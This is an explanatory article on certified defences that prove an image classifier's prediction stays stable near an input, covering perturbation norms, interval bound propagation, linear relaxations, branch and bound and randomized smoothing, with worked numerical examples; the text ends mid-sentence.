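# Certified defences that keep a classifier's prediction stable near each input

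## What a certified defence promises

A certified defence is a method of training or wrapping a classifier so that one can prove, for a particular input, that no small change to it will alter the predicted class. The classifier is usually a neural network that sorts images, but the idea applies to any model that assigns inputs to a fixed list of classes. Research on certified defences grew out of the discovery of adversarial examples, which are inputs that a model misclassifies after someone has altered them very slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice. Most defences against adversarial examples are supported by experiments in which known attacks fail, whereas a certified defence is supported by a mathematical argument that covers every attack within a stated limit, including attacks not yet invented.

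### From one altered image to a ball of images

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave the best-known adversarial example in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They gave a photograph of a panda to GoogLeNet, an image classifier for the large photograph collection ImageNet. For each pixel value, they worked out whether raising or lowering it would increase the network's loss, which measures how wrong a prediction is. They then moved each value by 0.007 in that direction, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. The picture looked the same, but GoogLeNet now classified the panda as a "gibbon", the label given in the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019).

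Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect with arithmetic. Suppose a model computes a weighted sum of n input values, with weights of average size m. An attacker who shifts every value by ε, each in the harmful direction, changes the sum by ε × m × n. With 100,000 inputs, an average weight of 0.01 and ε = 0.007, the sum changes by 7, although no single input has changed noticeably. Images have many input values, so tiny changes to each can add up to a large change in the sum.

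The perturbation ball around an input x collects everything such an attacker may submit:

B(x, ε) = { x′ : ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε }

The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of a change. Under the l-infinity norm, the size is the largest change to any single value, so every pixel may change by up to ε at once. Under the l2 norm, the size is the straight-line distance, so a large change to one pixel reduces how much the others can change.

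Now let the classifier give each class i a score f_i(x), and let F(x) be the class with the highest score. A certificate at x with radius ε is a proof that

F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ in B(x, ε).

One usually proves this through margins. If c is the predicted class, it is enough to show that the minimum of f_c(x′) − f_j(x′) over the ball is above zero for every other class j. Class c then has the highest score everywhere in the ball.

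For a linear classifier with two classes, the proof takes one line. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) starts from this case. Within an l-infinity ball of radius ε, the margin can fall by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and some point in the ball attains exactly that fall. In the example above, the absolute weights sum to 1,000. An input with a margin of 2 therefore has a certified radius of 2/1,000 = 0.002, and at ε = 0.007 an attacker can certainly flip its prediction. A deep network has no such simple proof, because its response to a change in the input varies within the ball.

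A certified defence guarantees that a classifier's prediction stays the same near a given input, not that the prediction is correct. A classifier that answers "panda" to everything has a perfect certificate at every input. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that a certificate bounds the distance to the nearest input on which the class changes. If the starting prediction is wrong, perhaps because an attacker has already altered the input, the certificate shows only that the wrong answer is stable.

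### The training goal and the maximum inside it

Ordinary training lowers the average loss on the training examples. To make a model stable as well as accurate, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set a harder goal. With θ for the network's parameters, y for the true label, δ for the perturbation and L for the loss, it reads

minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

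The inner maximum is the highest loss an attacker can cause on one example, and the outer minimisation trains the model to reduce it. Under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, a loss below 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) means that the true class has a probability above one half. An inner maximum below 0.69 would therefore guarantee that every point in the ball gets the right label.

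Nobody can compute this maximum for a network of useful size. The loss has many peaks inside the ball, and a search that climbs one may miss a higher one. The difficulty comes from the network's neurons. A ReLU, the most common kind, passes a positive value unchanged and turns a negative value into zero. If we fix which neurons are on and which are off, the network is linear and the problem is easy, but n neurons allow up to 2ⁿ combinations. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential running time in the worst case. Their test networks, prototypes for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, had 300 ReLUs each, so a naive case-by-case check could involve about 10⁹⁰ sub-problems. Their solver still proved several properties because it could work without splitting most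 neurons into on and off cases.

Training needs the maximum for every example, again and again, so it has to use a substitute. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, sets out the two available kinds as bounds on either side of the true value:

loss at the point an attack finds ≤ worst loss in the ball ≤ loss computed from proven bounds

Adversarial training uses the left-hand side. Its standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), increases the loss in small steps and moves the input back into the ball whenever a step leaves it. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around single images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This gave them reason to trust the attack, though they acknowledged that an isolated higher peak could still exist. Certified training uses the right-hand side.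 One method is interval bound propagation (IBP), which calculates a lower and an upper limit for every neuron, layer by layer.

Raghunathan and colleagues saw a practical danger in training a network to minimise the loss found by an attack. Where the attack is weak, this loss is low even though the true worst-case loss is high, so training is drawn towards networks on which the attack is weak. Minimising an upper bound on the worst-case loss avoids this problem, because a loose bound overstates the loss and training moves away from networks where the bound is loose. The drawback is that some of those networks are safe, but the bound is too loose to show it.

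### Why researchers turned to proofs

An attack can fail because no adversarial example exists or because the attack is weak. Around 2017 and 2018, stronger attacks showed that many defences had only survived weak ones. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten methods for detecting adversarial inputs and evaded all of them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from ICLR 2018 that had been presented as able to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the network. Seven owed their good results to obfuscated gradients, meaning that the defence corrupted the slope information that attacks follow but did not remove the adversarial examples. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partially.

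Adversarial training with PGD withstood the attacks of Athalye and colleagues. It kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, which did not contradict what Mądry and colleagues had claimed for it. So an unproven defence can hold up, but a good test score could not distinguish this one from those that failed. Athalye and colleagues explained that an attacker needs only one attack that works, whereas a defender has to show that none exists. They left two defences with provable claims out of their study.

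Raghunathan and colleagues wrote that they wanted to end the "arms race" between attacks and defences. They trained a network with one hidden layer on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. It misclassified 4.2% of unaltered test images, and a certificate proved that no l-infinity attack with ε = 0.1 could raise the error above 35%. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) lowered the proven limit to 5.8% at the same ε with a deeper, convolutional network. Both figures are upper bounds. No known attack raised the error to 35%, and the true worst case may have been much lower.

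### Three accuracies, and ten images

Reports on defences give up to three accuracy figures for the same model. Clean accuracy, which some papers call standard accuracy, is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Empirical robust accuracy is the share that the model still classifies correctly after a named attack has tried to change the prediction. Certified accuracy is the share that the model classifies correctly and for which a proof shows that the prediction stays the same throughout the ball around the input. The last two figures mean little without the norm and the radius.

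Suppose a tester runs ten images through a model, attacks each with PGD and then applies a verifier, a program that tries to prove stability.

| Images | Unperturbed prediction | PGD | Verifier | True situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | correct | finds nothing | proof | stable |
| 6 | correct | finds nothing | no proof | stable, but the verifier's bound is too loose |
| 7 | correct | finds nothing | no proof | an adversarial example exists that PGD missed |
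| 8 and 9 | correct | changes the class | no proof | unstable |
| 10 | wrong | not needed | proof | stable on the wrong class |

Clean accuracy is 90%, empirical robust accuracy 70% and certified accuracy 50%. Image 10 has a valid certificate but counts towards none of these figures because it is misclassified. The share of images that are both correct and truly stable is 60%, which the tester's results don't show. A stronger attack would change the prediction on image 7 and lower empirical robust accuracy to 60%, and a tighter verifier would certify image 6 and raise certified accuracy to 60%. *SoK: Certified Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) describes attacks as over-estimating this share and verifiers as under-estimating it.

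The gap between clean and certified accuracy can be wide on hard tasks. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) certified ImageNet classifiers by taking a majority vote over noisy copies of each image. At an l2 radius of 0.5, the classifiers reached 49% certified accuracy with 67% clean accuracy. At a radius of 3.0, certified accuracy was 12% and clean accuracy was 44%.

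### What a verifier's answer means

When a verifier reports a proof, the input is stable. Li and colleagues call a verifier complete if "not verified" always means that an adversarial example exists in the ball, as it does for images 7, 8 and 9. An incomplete verifier may also fail to verify a stable input, such as image 6. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) calls such cases false negatives and points out that a model can look weak only because the verifier does not suit the way the model was trained.

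Most complete verifiers use branch and bound. They compute a quick lower limit on the margin, and if it is not above zero, they split the problem, for example by whether a certain ReLU is on or off, and bound each part again. Given enough time, they always reach a definite answer. Incomplete verifiers stop after the quick limit, and IBP needs the least computation of them. Verifiers have to trade precision for speed. Li and colleagues cite a proof that, unless P = NP, no verifier that runs in polynomial time can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the true radius.

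In practice, complete verifiers run under a time limit, and a timeout leaves it undecided whether the prediction is stable. In the yearly competition for these tools, a correct answer earns 10 points, a timeout earns none and a wrong answer loses 150 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). A benchmark of 100 problems gets at most six hours, or 3.6 minutes per problem. Verifiers often cannot solve hard problems within such limits, according to *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026). Whether they succeed also depends heavily on how the network was trained. Li and colleagues report that complete verifiers can certify high robustness for small adversarially trained networks, but De Palma finds that verifiers in general still cannot certify adversarially trained networks in reasonable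 time. A network may therefore be quite stable but have almost no certified accuracy.

Guarantees also differ in how certain they are. A deterministic verifier never certifies an unstable input, while a probabilistic one may do so with a small chance α that the user fixes in advance. For example, α = 0.1% allows about ten false certificates on average over 10,000 unstable inputs. This chance comes from the verifier's random sampling and does not depend on the attacker's skill. Randomized smoothing, the noise-based method of Cohen and colleagues, gives probabilistic guarantees because a neural network's voting probabilities have to be estimated from samples.

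### The privacy question

Training can enforce stability only around the training examples. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, argued that each training record may therefore influence the finished model more, which could make the model behave differently near those records than near new ones. An outsider could exploit the difference through membership inference, an attack that guesses whether a given record was in the training set. If the model was trained on a hospital's patient files, a correct guess reveals that someone was a patient there. Song and colleagues found a higher risk for all six defences they tested, three of them certified. The usual formal protection is differential privacy, which provably limits how much changing one training record can shift the distribution of models that training might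 produce. A robustness certificate instead limits the effect of changing an input to the finished model, so proving one guarantee does not prove the other.

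## Choosing the perturbations and the radius to cover

Anyone who builds a certified defence first has to choose a norm and a radius, which define the perturbation ball. The training, the proof and the reported accuracy all depend on this choice. If the ball is too small, an attacker can leave it with a change that nobody would notice. If it is too large, it contains images of another class, and a certificate then proves that the classifier mislabels those images.

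### How much an l2 radius allows

Researchers usually put pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, so an l-infinity radius of 8/255 lets every value move by up to eight of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. An l2 radius is harder to picture because it limits the combined change across all the values. For ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues report that a radius of 1.0 allows a change of 255 steps to one pixel, 80 steps to each of ten pixels, 25 steps to each of 100 pixels or 8 steps to each of 1,000 pixels.

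Within an l2 radius of 1.0, an attacker who changes k values equally can move each by up to 255/√k steps. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so an attacker who changes them all equally can move each by only 0.66 of a step, which is less than an image file can record. The change that made GoogLeNet label an image as a gibbon moved every value by about one step. Its l2 size is about 1.5, so a certificate with radius 1.0 would not have covered it. The ImageNet classifiers of Cohen and colleagues reached 37% certified accuracy at radius 1.0 and 19% at radius 2.0.

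### Converting between norms

To cover an l-infinity ball with an l2 certificate, the l2 ball has to reach the corners, where all d values have changed by the full ε. The l2 length of such a change is the square root of d × ε², so the certificate needs a radius of at least

r = ε√d.

| Images | Number of values d | l-infinity radius ε | l2 radius needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.1 | 2.8 |
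| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 2/255 | 0.43 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 8/255 | 1.74 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 1/255 | 1.52 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 8/255 | 12.2 |

Converting an l-infinity certificate to l2 is wasteful too. An l2 attacker may put the whole perturbation into one value, so an l-infinity certificate of 8/255 covers only an l2 ball of radius 8/255, or about 0.03. Cullen and colleagues give the general rule that if a certificate has radius r in the l_p norm, an attack may exist at any l_q size above min(d^(1/q − 1/p), 1) × r. They warn that an attacker can exploit this by using a different norm from the defender.

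A method that certifies only l2 balls is unlikely to cover the l-infinity perturbation of 8/255 on ImageNet in the last row of the table. Cohen and colleagues list ImageNet results only up to a radius of 3.0, where certified accuracy had already fallen to 12%, and 8/255 would need a radius four times as large. An l2 method can still be useful against l-infinity attacks on small images when ε is small, as the second row shows.

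Cohen and colleagues proved that, for randomized smoothing with Gaussian noise, the largest region that can be certified from the split of noisy votes alone is an l2 ball. For any perturbation outside the ball, some base classifier with the same vote split would give a different smoothed prediction. A better proof therefore could not enlarge the region without using more information about the classifier.

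Other kinds of noise have a similar limit. In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) proved that if a noise distribution can certify an l-infinity radius ε for all base classifiers, its average squared noise must grow at least in proportion to d × ε² in 99% of the pixels, where d is the input dimension. Because pixel values have a fixed range, the noise obscures the content of large enough images. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) adds that, as dimension grows, the certificates from Gaussian noise shrink about as slowly as those from any alternative.

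These results assume that the certifier uses only the votes under one noise distribution. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) suggests sampling from two distributions as a possible way around them. In *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) split an image into two smaller ones and smooth each separately. They report that the upper limit on the l2 radius then falls as 1/√m + 1/√n, where m + n = d, rather than 1/√d. With two equal halves, this is about 2.8/√d, so the limit is higher but still falls with dimension, and the guarantee is still for l2.

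### When the ball contains another class

Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that makes people see a different class in the image x. A certificate with a radius above ε*(x) covers at least one image of another class, and it validly proves that the classifier gives that image the same label as x, which is now wrong. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) describes such inputs, where the true class changes but the prediction does not, as invariance-based adversarial examples.

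Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, looked for altered digits that people would read as a different digit. They used MNIST, where many researchers considered robustness nearly solved. For a given digit, they rotated training images of other classes by up to 20 degrees, shifted them by up to six pixels, and sheared or resized them to find a close match. They then changed each pixel of the digit by at most 0.3 towards the match. A second attack changed as few pixels as possible, 26 out of 784 on average. Forty people labelled the results, mixed with unaltered digits, and an attack succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit.

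The few-pixel attack succeeded on 55% of the images and the l-infinity attack on 21%, according to the paper's table, although its text gives 48 and 14 out of 100. Nearly every classifier, including the undefended one, kept the old label on the successful l-infinity examples, so it was unclear whether robust training was the cause.

A year later, the same five researchers published a better comparison in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020). It added a radius of 0.4, an undefended ResNet-18 (a standard image network) and a set of digits that one of the researchers had altered by hand in an image editor.

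| l-infinity radius | Method | Images on which people saw a new digit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | automatic | 21% |
| 0.3 | by hand | 26% |
| 0.4 | automatic | 37% |
| 0.4 | by hand | 88% |

On the successful examples at 0.3, the undefended network gave the new label 33% of the time, and a network adversarially trained with PGD at that radius never did. The sample is small because only about a fifth of the automatic attacks had succeeded. But the researchers also trained networks at radii from 0 to 0.4, and the networks agreed with people less often as the radius rose. Even networks trained at radii below 0.1 did worse than the undefended one.

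Tramèr and colleagues then tested a certified network that Zhang and colleagues had released in 2019, with a proven accuracy of at least 87% at ε = 0.4. On the 100 automatic examples at that radius, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63% (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the 50 handmade examples, it agreed with people on 12%. A classifier that never changed its answer would agree with people on 63% and 12%, because people had changed their answers on 37% and 88% of the images. The network therefore kept its predictions stable, as its certificate required, and agreed with people so rarely because the radius was too large.

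A network can learn to be this stable and still score well on the test set by relying on features that predict the class only within the dataset. MNIST digits are centred, upright and tidy, and the altered digits do not occur among them. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of the number of bright pixels, which is a fair sign of an 8 in MNIST and survives changes of 0.4 to every pixel. When they rotated and shifted the training digits, such features became less useful, and the networks' labels matched people's more often, though still less often than an undefended network's did.

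A smaller radius only partly solves the problem, because norms do not measure what people see. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, changing the image by an l2 distance of 19. Random noise of the same size left the goldfinch plainly visible. A classifier that is stable over a ball of that size calls the pineapple a goldfinch, while one that is stable only over a smaller ball has no protection against some harmless changes. They also proved that it is as hard to construct a distance that always places images of the same class closer than images of other classes as it is to construct a perfect classifier, since with such a distance it would be enough to label each image by its nearest neighbour.

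### Replies and later measurements

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) reports the l-infinity distance from each image to the nearest training image of another class in four image datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10. Apart from a handful of noisy examples, these distances were three to seven times the usual radii, so a classifier can in principle be both accurate and stable on these datasets. This result is consistent with the altered digits because it compares only images in the datasets, and an attacker can submit others.

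Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, confirmed the trade-off with their own MNIST network. Adversarial training at ε = 0.3 raised its accuracy under PGD from 0% to 88.9%, but lowered its accuracy on the handmade digits of Tramèr and colleagues from 80.0% to 57.9%. Training a network on both kinds of adversarial example at once reduced the trade-off but did not remove it, with accuracies of 79.0% under PGD and 71.0% on the handmade digits. This training also required human labels for 500 altered digits, because the automatic method's labels proved unreliable.

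On CIFAR-10, researchers have long treated an l-infinity radius of 8/255 as safe. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) call changes of that size imperceptible. They found that some attacked images looked partly like another class at 16/255, and many did at 32/255. Ordinary adversarial training teaches the classifier to keep the original label for such images, and the clean accuracy of classifiers trained this way fell from 81% at 8/255 to 65% at 16/255. Their method lets the prediction shift partway toward another class when a large perturbation makes the image resemble it.

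Even a radius of 8/255 now looks less safe. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a network that withstood a strong suite of attacks on 73.7% of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 attacked images that the network got wrong. An image counted as valid if two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. The other 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, about 280 images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, and the rest had no clearly recognisable content.

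Three labellers from the research team are a small sample, and CIFAR-10 images are so tiny that they are hard to recognise even when unaltered. However, the same people scored about 25 percentage points higher on the unaltered versions, so the attack caused much of the confusion. If their judgements are right, then for 7% of the test images, the ball of radius 8/255 contains a picture with no recognisable trace of the original class. Perfect certified accuracy at this radius would then be a defect, because the classifier would have to give those pictures the original label.

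Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs of digits were easier to turn into each other than others, so one radius for a whole dataset will be too large for some images and too small for others. A builder can repeat their check with little effort by altering a few dozen inputs by hand within the proposed ball and asking people who have not seen the originals what the altered inputs show. If their answers differ from the original labels, the radius is too large.

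### Changes that a small ball leaves out

An attacker can also rotate or translate an image, and Cullen and colleagues point out that certificates for norm balls are unlikely to cover these changes. If someone shifts a white digit on a black background by one pixel, pixels along its edges change from black to white. The l-infinity distance is then close to 1, although a reader would still see the same digit.

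Patches can also fall far outside every radius in this section's ImageNet examples. A sticker of 50 × 50 pixels covers 5% of a 224 × 224 photograph. If it changes each of its 7,500 values by half the range, the l2 distance is 43 and the l-infinity distance is 0.5. Such attacks are practical. Rauter and colleagues cite work in which printed eyeglass frames fooled face-recognition software. Text needs a different measure, such as the number of edits.

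A norm ball is therefore a good model of an attacker who can add faint noise to a digital file, but a poor model of one who can photograph, print or cut out images. Increasing the radius does not fix this, because a ball large enough to contain the image with the sticker would also contain photographs of other things.

### Which route fits which ball

Most defences that train for robustness, including the three certified ones that Song and colleagues tested, use l-infinity balls. Methods that bound a network layer by layer handle these balls directly, because they start from a separate range for each input value. Cullen and colleagues point out that these methods need a lot of computing time and memory, and more as the network grows. In 2025 they still considered the methods infeasible for complex architectures or high-dimensional data.

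Lipschitz networks, which limit how fast the output can change, can certify ten times faster than randomized smoothing, but they work with fewer architectures and often give smaller radii. Smoothing works with almost any network and needs only enough memory to hold it. It has to run the network on many noisy copies of each input, but a user with several processors can run the copies in parallel.

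| Ball to cover | Model and images | Computation available per input | Suitable route | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | small network, already trained | minutes | complete verifier | often runs out of time |
| l-infinity | small or medium network that you can train | about one pass, with ample time and memory | layer-by-layer bounds, such as IBP | loose bounds on networks without certified training |
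| l2 | network whose architecture you can choose | about one pass | Lipschitz network | fewer architectures, often smaller radii |
| l2 | any network that copes with noisy inputs, including large ones | many passes | randomized smoothing | a small chance of a false certificate |
| l-infinity with small ε | large network, small images | many passes | randomized smoothing at l2 radius ε√d | pays for a much larger ball than it needs |
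| l-infinity at 8/255 | large network, ImageNet photographs | any | none of these | only attack tests remain, without proof |

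## Bounding a network's outputs layer by layer

Certifying an l-infinity ball requires a lower limit on the margin that holds for every input in the ball. Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes this limit by tracking only a lower and an upper bound for each neuron. Tighter forms of bound propagation also track how each neuron depends on the input, which takes more time and memory.

### The rules of interval bound propagation

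*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives one rule for each kind of layer. Each layer receives a lower limit l and an upper limit u for every incoming value. For the first layer, these are x − ε and x + ε.

An affine layer computes weighted sums and adds constants, so it turns its input z into Wz + b, where W holds the weights and b the constants. Convolutional layers are of this kind too. The rule is simplest if we describe each interval by its centre μ = (l + u)/2 and its radius r = (u − l)/2:

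new centre = Wμ + b

new radius = |W| r

Here |W| is the matrix of absolute weights. The centre passes through the layer as an ordinary input would. The radius is calculated with absolute values because, in the worst case, every incoming value moves in whichever direction changes the sum most. The new limits are the new centre minus and plus the new radius.

A ReLU never decreases when its input rises, so its output is lowest at the lower limit and highest at the upper limit:

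new lower limit = ReLU(l), new upper limit = ReLU(u)

The same rule works for other activation functions that never decrease, such as the sigmoid. At the end of the network, IBP has an interval for every class score. If c is the predicted class, the prediction is stable when

(lower limit of f_c) − (upper limit of f_j) > 0 for every other class j.

Gowal and colleagues tighten this test by using IBP to bound the margin f_c − f_j directly, without first bounding the two scores from the last affine layer. They can do this because the margin is itself a weighted sum of the last hidden neurons. The whole calculation takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network.

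### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), margin = h₂ − h₁

At the input (1, 0.5), h₁ is 0.5, h₂ is 1.5 and the margin is 1. The table shows the results of applying the IBP rules at two radii.

| Quantity | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.75 to 1.25 |
| x₂ | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
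| h₁ | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0 to 1 |
| h₂ | 1.3 to 1.7 | 1 to 2 |
| IBP lower limit on the margin | 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| True minimum of the margin | 0.8 | 0.5 |

In both balls, x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂ are never negative, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged. The margin is then (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, and its minimum is twice the lowest value of x₂. IBP certifies the input at ε = 0.1 but not at ε = 0.25, where its lower bound of 0 does not prove that the margin is positive.

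The intervals for h₁ and h₂ are both exact, so the error must come from combining them. At ε = 0.25, h₂ falls to 1 only at the input (0.75, 0.25), and h₁ rises to 1 only at (1.25, 0.25). No single input produces both extremes, but the intervals do not show which inputs produce them. IBP therefore subtracts the highest h₁ from the lowest h₂ as if the two neurons had separate inputs. This gives a lower limit of 1 − 4ε on the margin, while the true minimum is 1 − 2ε. IBP can certify only radii below 0.25, half the radius at which the true minimum reaches zero.

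In the same network, bounding the margin directly gives a tighter limit than bounding each score separately. Suppose the last layer computes the scores h₁ + h₂ and 2h₁, whose difference is again h₂ − h₁. At ε = 0.1, the direct lower limit on the margin is 0.6. Separate intervals give a lowest first score of 1.6 and a highest second score of 1.4, so the lower limit is only 0.2.

### Linear bounds

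*Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) describes one way to recover the lost information, by solving an optimisation problem for each neuron's limits. This gives tighter limits but takes much longer than interval arithmetic. Linear relaxations are a compromise that encloses each neuron's output between straight lines, so a verifier can still express the margin in terms of the original inputs.

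A ReLU needs such lines only if it is ambiguous, meaning that its input can be negative or positive within the ball. If the input ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, the graph of the ReLU bends at zero, and the smallest convex shape around it is a triangle. For a ReLU with input z and output h, the triangle's sides are

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

A theorem in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that if we replace every ambiguous ReLU with its triangle, the enlarged set still contains every combination of neuron values that the real network can produce. A positive margin over the enlarged set therefore proves that the real margin is positive.

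Finding the smallest margin over the triangles is a linear program, a standard optimisation problem that becomes slow when it has a variable for every neuron. Wong and Kolter avoided solving it by using its dual, a companion problem in which every admissible solution gives a lower bound on the margin. They could therefore compute one admissible solution by formula instead of searching for the best one. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) treat this method as equivalent to bounding each ambiguous ReLU between two parallel lines. The upper line is the sloping top of the triangle, and the lower line has the same slope but passes through zero.

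CROWN, a 2018 method that other researchers call DeepPoly, uses the same upper line but chooses between two lower lines. To keep the area between the upper and lower lines small, it uses h ≥ 0 if the range extends at least as far below zero as above it, and h ≥ z otherwise.

CROWN bounds the margin by working backwards through the network. It replaces each neuron in the formula for the margin with its lower line if the coefficient is positive and its upper line if the coefficient is negative. It repeats this layer by layer until only the inputs remain, then inserts the worst input values. In the example at ε = 0.25, neither neuron is ambiguous, so the formula becomes 2x₂ and the limit is exactly 0.5.

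At ε = 0.4, the input to h₁ ranges from −0.3 to 1.3, so h₁ is ambiguous. The margin subtracts h₁, so the verifier needs its upper line:

h₁ ≤ 1.3/1.6 × (x₁ − x₂ + 0.3) = 0.8125 (x₁ − x₂ + 0.3)

margin ≥ x₁ + x₂ − 0.8125 (x₁ − x₂ + 0.3) = 0.1875 x₁ + 1.8125 x₂ − 0.24375

The right-hand side is lowest at x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.1, where it equals 0.05. This positive bound certifies the input, whereas the IBP bound of −0.6 does not.

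The extra precision takes more computation because every neuron's range needs its own calculation back to the input. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) report in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* that CROWN's computation grows quadratically with the network's depth. The hybrid CROWN-IBP uses IBP for the hidden neurons and CROWN only for the output, so its computation grows linearly with depth. Jovanović and colleagues ran out of memory when they tried to train a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with full CROWN bounds.

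### Branch and bound

At ε = 0.45, the linear lower bound on the example's margin falls to −0.1, although the true minimum is 0.1. Branch and bound removes this error by considering the two states of h₁ separately. If h₁ is on, the margin is 2x₂, which is at least 0.1. If h₁ is off, the margin is x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.6. Both bounds are positive, so the prediction is stable.

| ε | IBP | Linear bound | Branch and bound (true minimum) |
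|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| 0.45 | −0.8 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

One split was enough here, but exact verification is NP-complete, and each further ambiguous ReLU can double the number of parts. A verifier stops splitting a part once that part's bound is positive, so a tighter bound reduces the number of splits. According to De Palma, the leading verifiers compute fast linear bounds for many parts at once on graphics processors.

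An exact search can also find adversarial examples that an attack misses. Gowal and colleagues show a handwritten eight that a small network still classified correctly after a PGD attack with ε = 0.1, run for 200 steps from each of ten random starts. An exhaustive search of the same ball found a version that the network classified as a two.

Running times are long even for networks whose training made them easy to verify. De Palma allows up to 600 seconds per image. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* reports that verifying the CIFAR-10 networks from a single training method at ε = 2/255 took 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. A limit of 100 seconds reduced this to 208 hours without changing which networks offered the best combinations of clean and certified accuracy. Someone who mainly wants to compare networks can therefore use a short limit.

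### Training on the bound

To train on IBP bounds, Gowal and colleagues build a vector of worst-case scores, using the lower bound for the true class and the upper bound for every other class, and apply the usual cross-entropy loss to it. Computing the bounds takes only weighted sums, absolute values and ReLUs, so ordinary gradient methods can reduce this loss.

With two classes, the loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the lower limit on the margin. In the worked example, the loss on the unperturbed input is 0.31. At ε = 0.25, the true worst-case loss is 0.47 and the IBP loss is 0.69, which corresponds to m = 0, where the bound no longer proves that the prediction is stable.

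Training can lower this loss by making the network more stable or by changing the weights so that the bound becomes tighter. For example, a second network with margin 2 × ReLU(x₂) has the same margin as the first throughout the ball of radius 0.25, but IBP bounds it exactly because x₂ enters only once. Its IBP loss at ε = 0.25 is 0.47, so training on the bound would favour it over the first network even though both are equally stable.

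Gowal and colleagues found that real networks adapt in a similar way. For networks trained with IBP, they compared the IBP upper bound on the error with the bound from a slow, exact solver, using a looser method when the solver ran out of time. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the IBP bound was 8.21% and the solver bound was 8.05%. On CIFAR-10, the bounds were 68.44% and 67.96% at ε = 8/255, but further apart at ε = 2/255, at 55.88% and 49.98%.

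This adaptation lowers the network's clean accuracy. Many accurate networks have neurons whose effects cancel, like the first network in the example, and IBP training steers away from such networks. Balauca and colleagues describe the effect as severe regularisation, which reduces the range of functions the network can use.

### Raising the radius gradually

At the start of training, the intervals in a deep network are very wide. If a layer has 100 inputs with an average absolute weight of 0.1, it multiplies a common radius by ten, and three such layers multiply it by 1,000. Gowal and colleagues therefore start with ε = 0 and slowly raise it to the target. They also weight the loss between unperturbed and worst-case scores:

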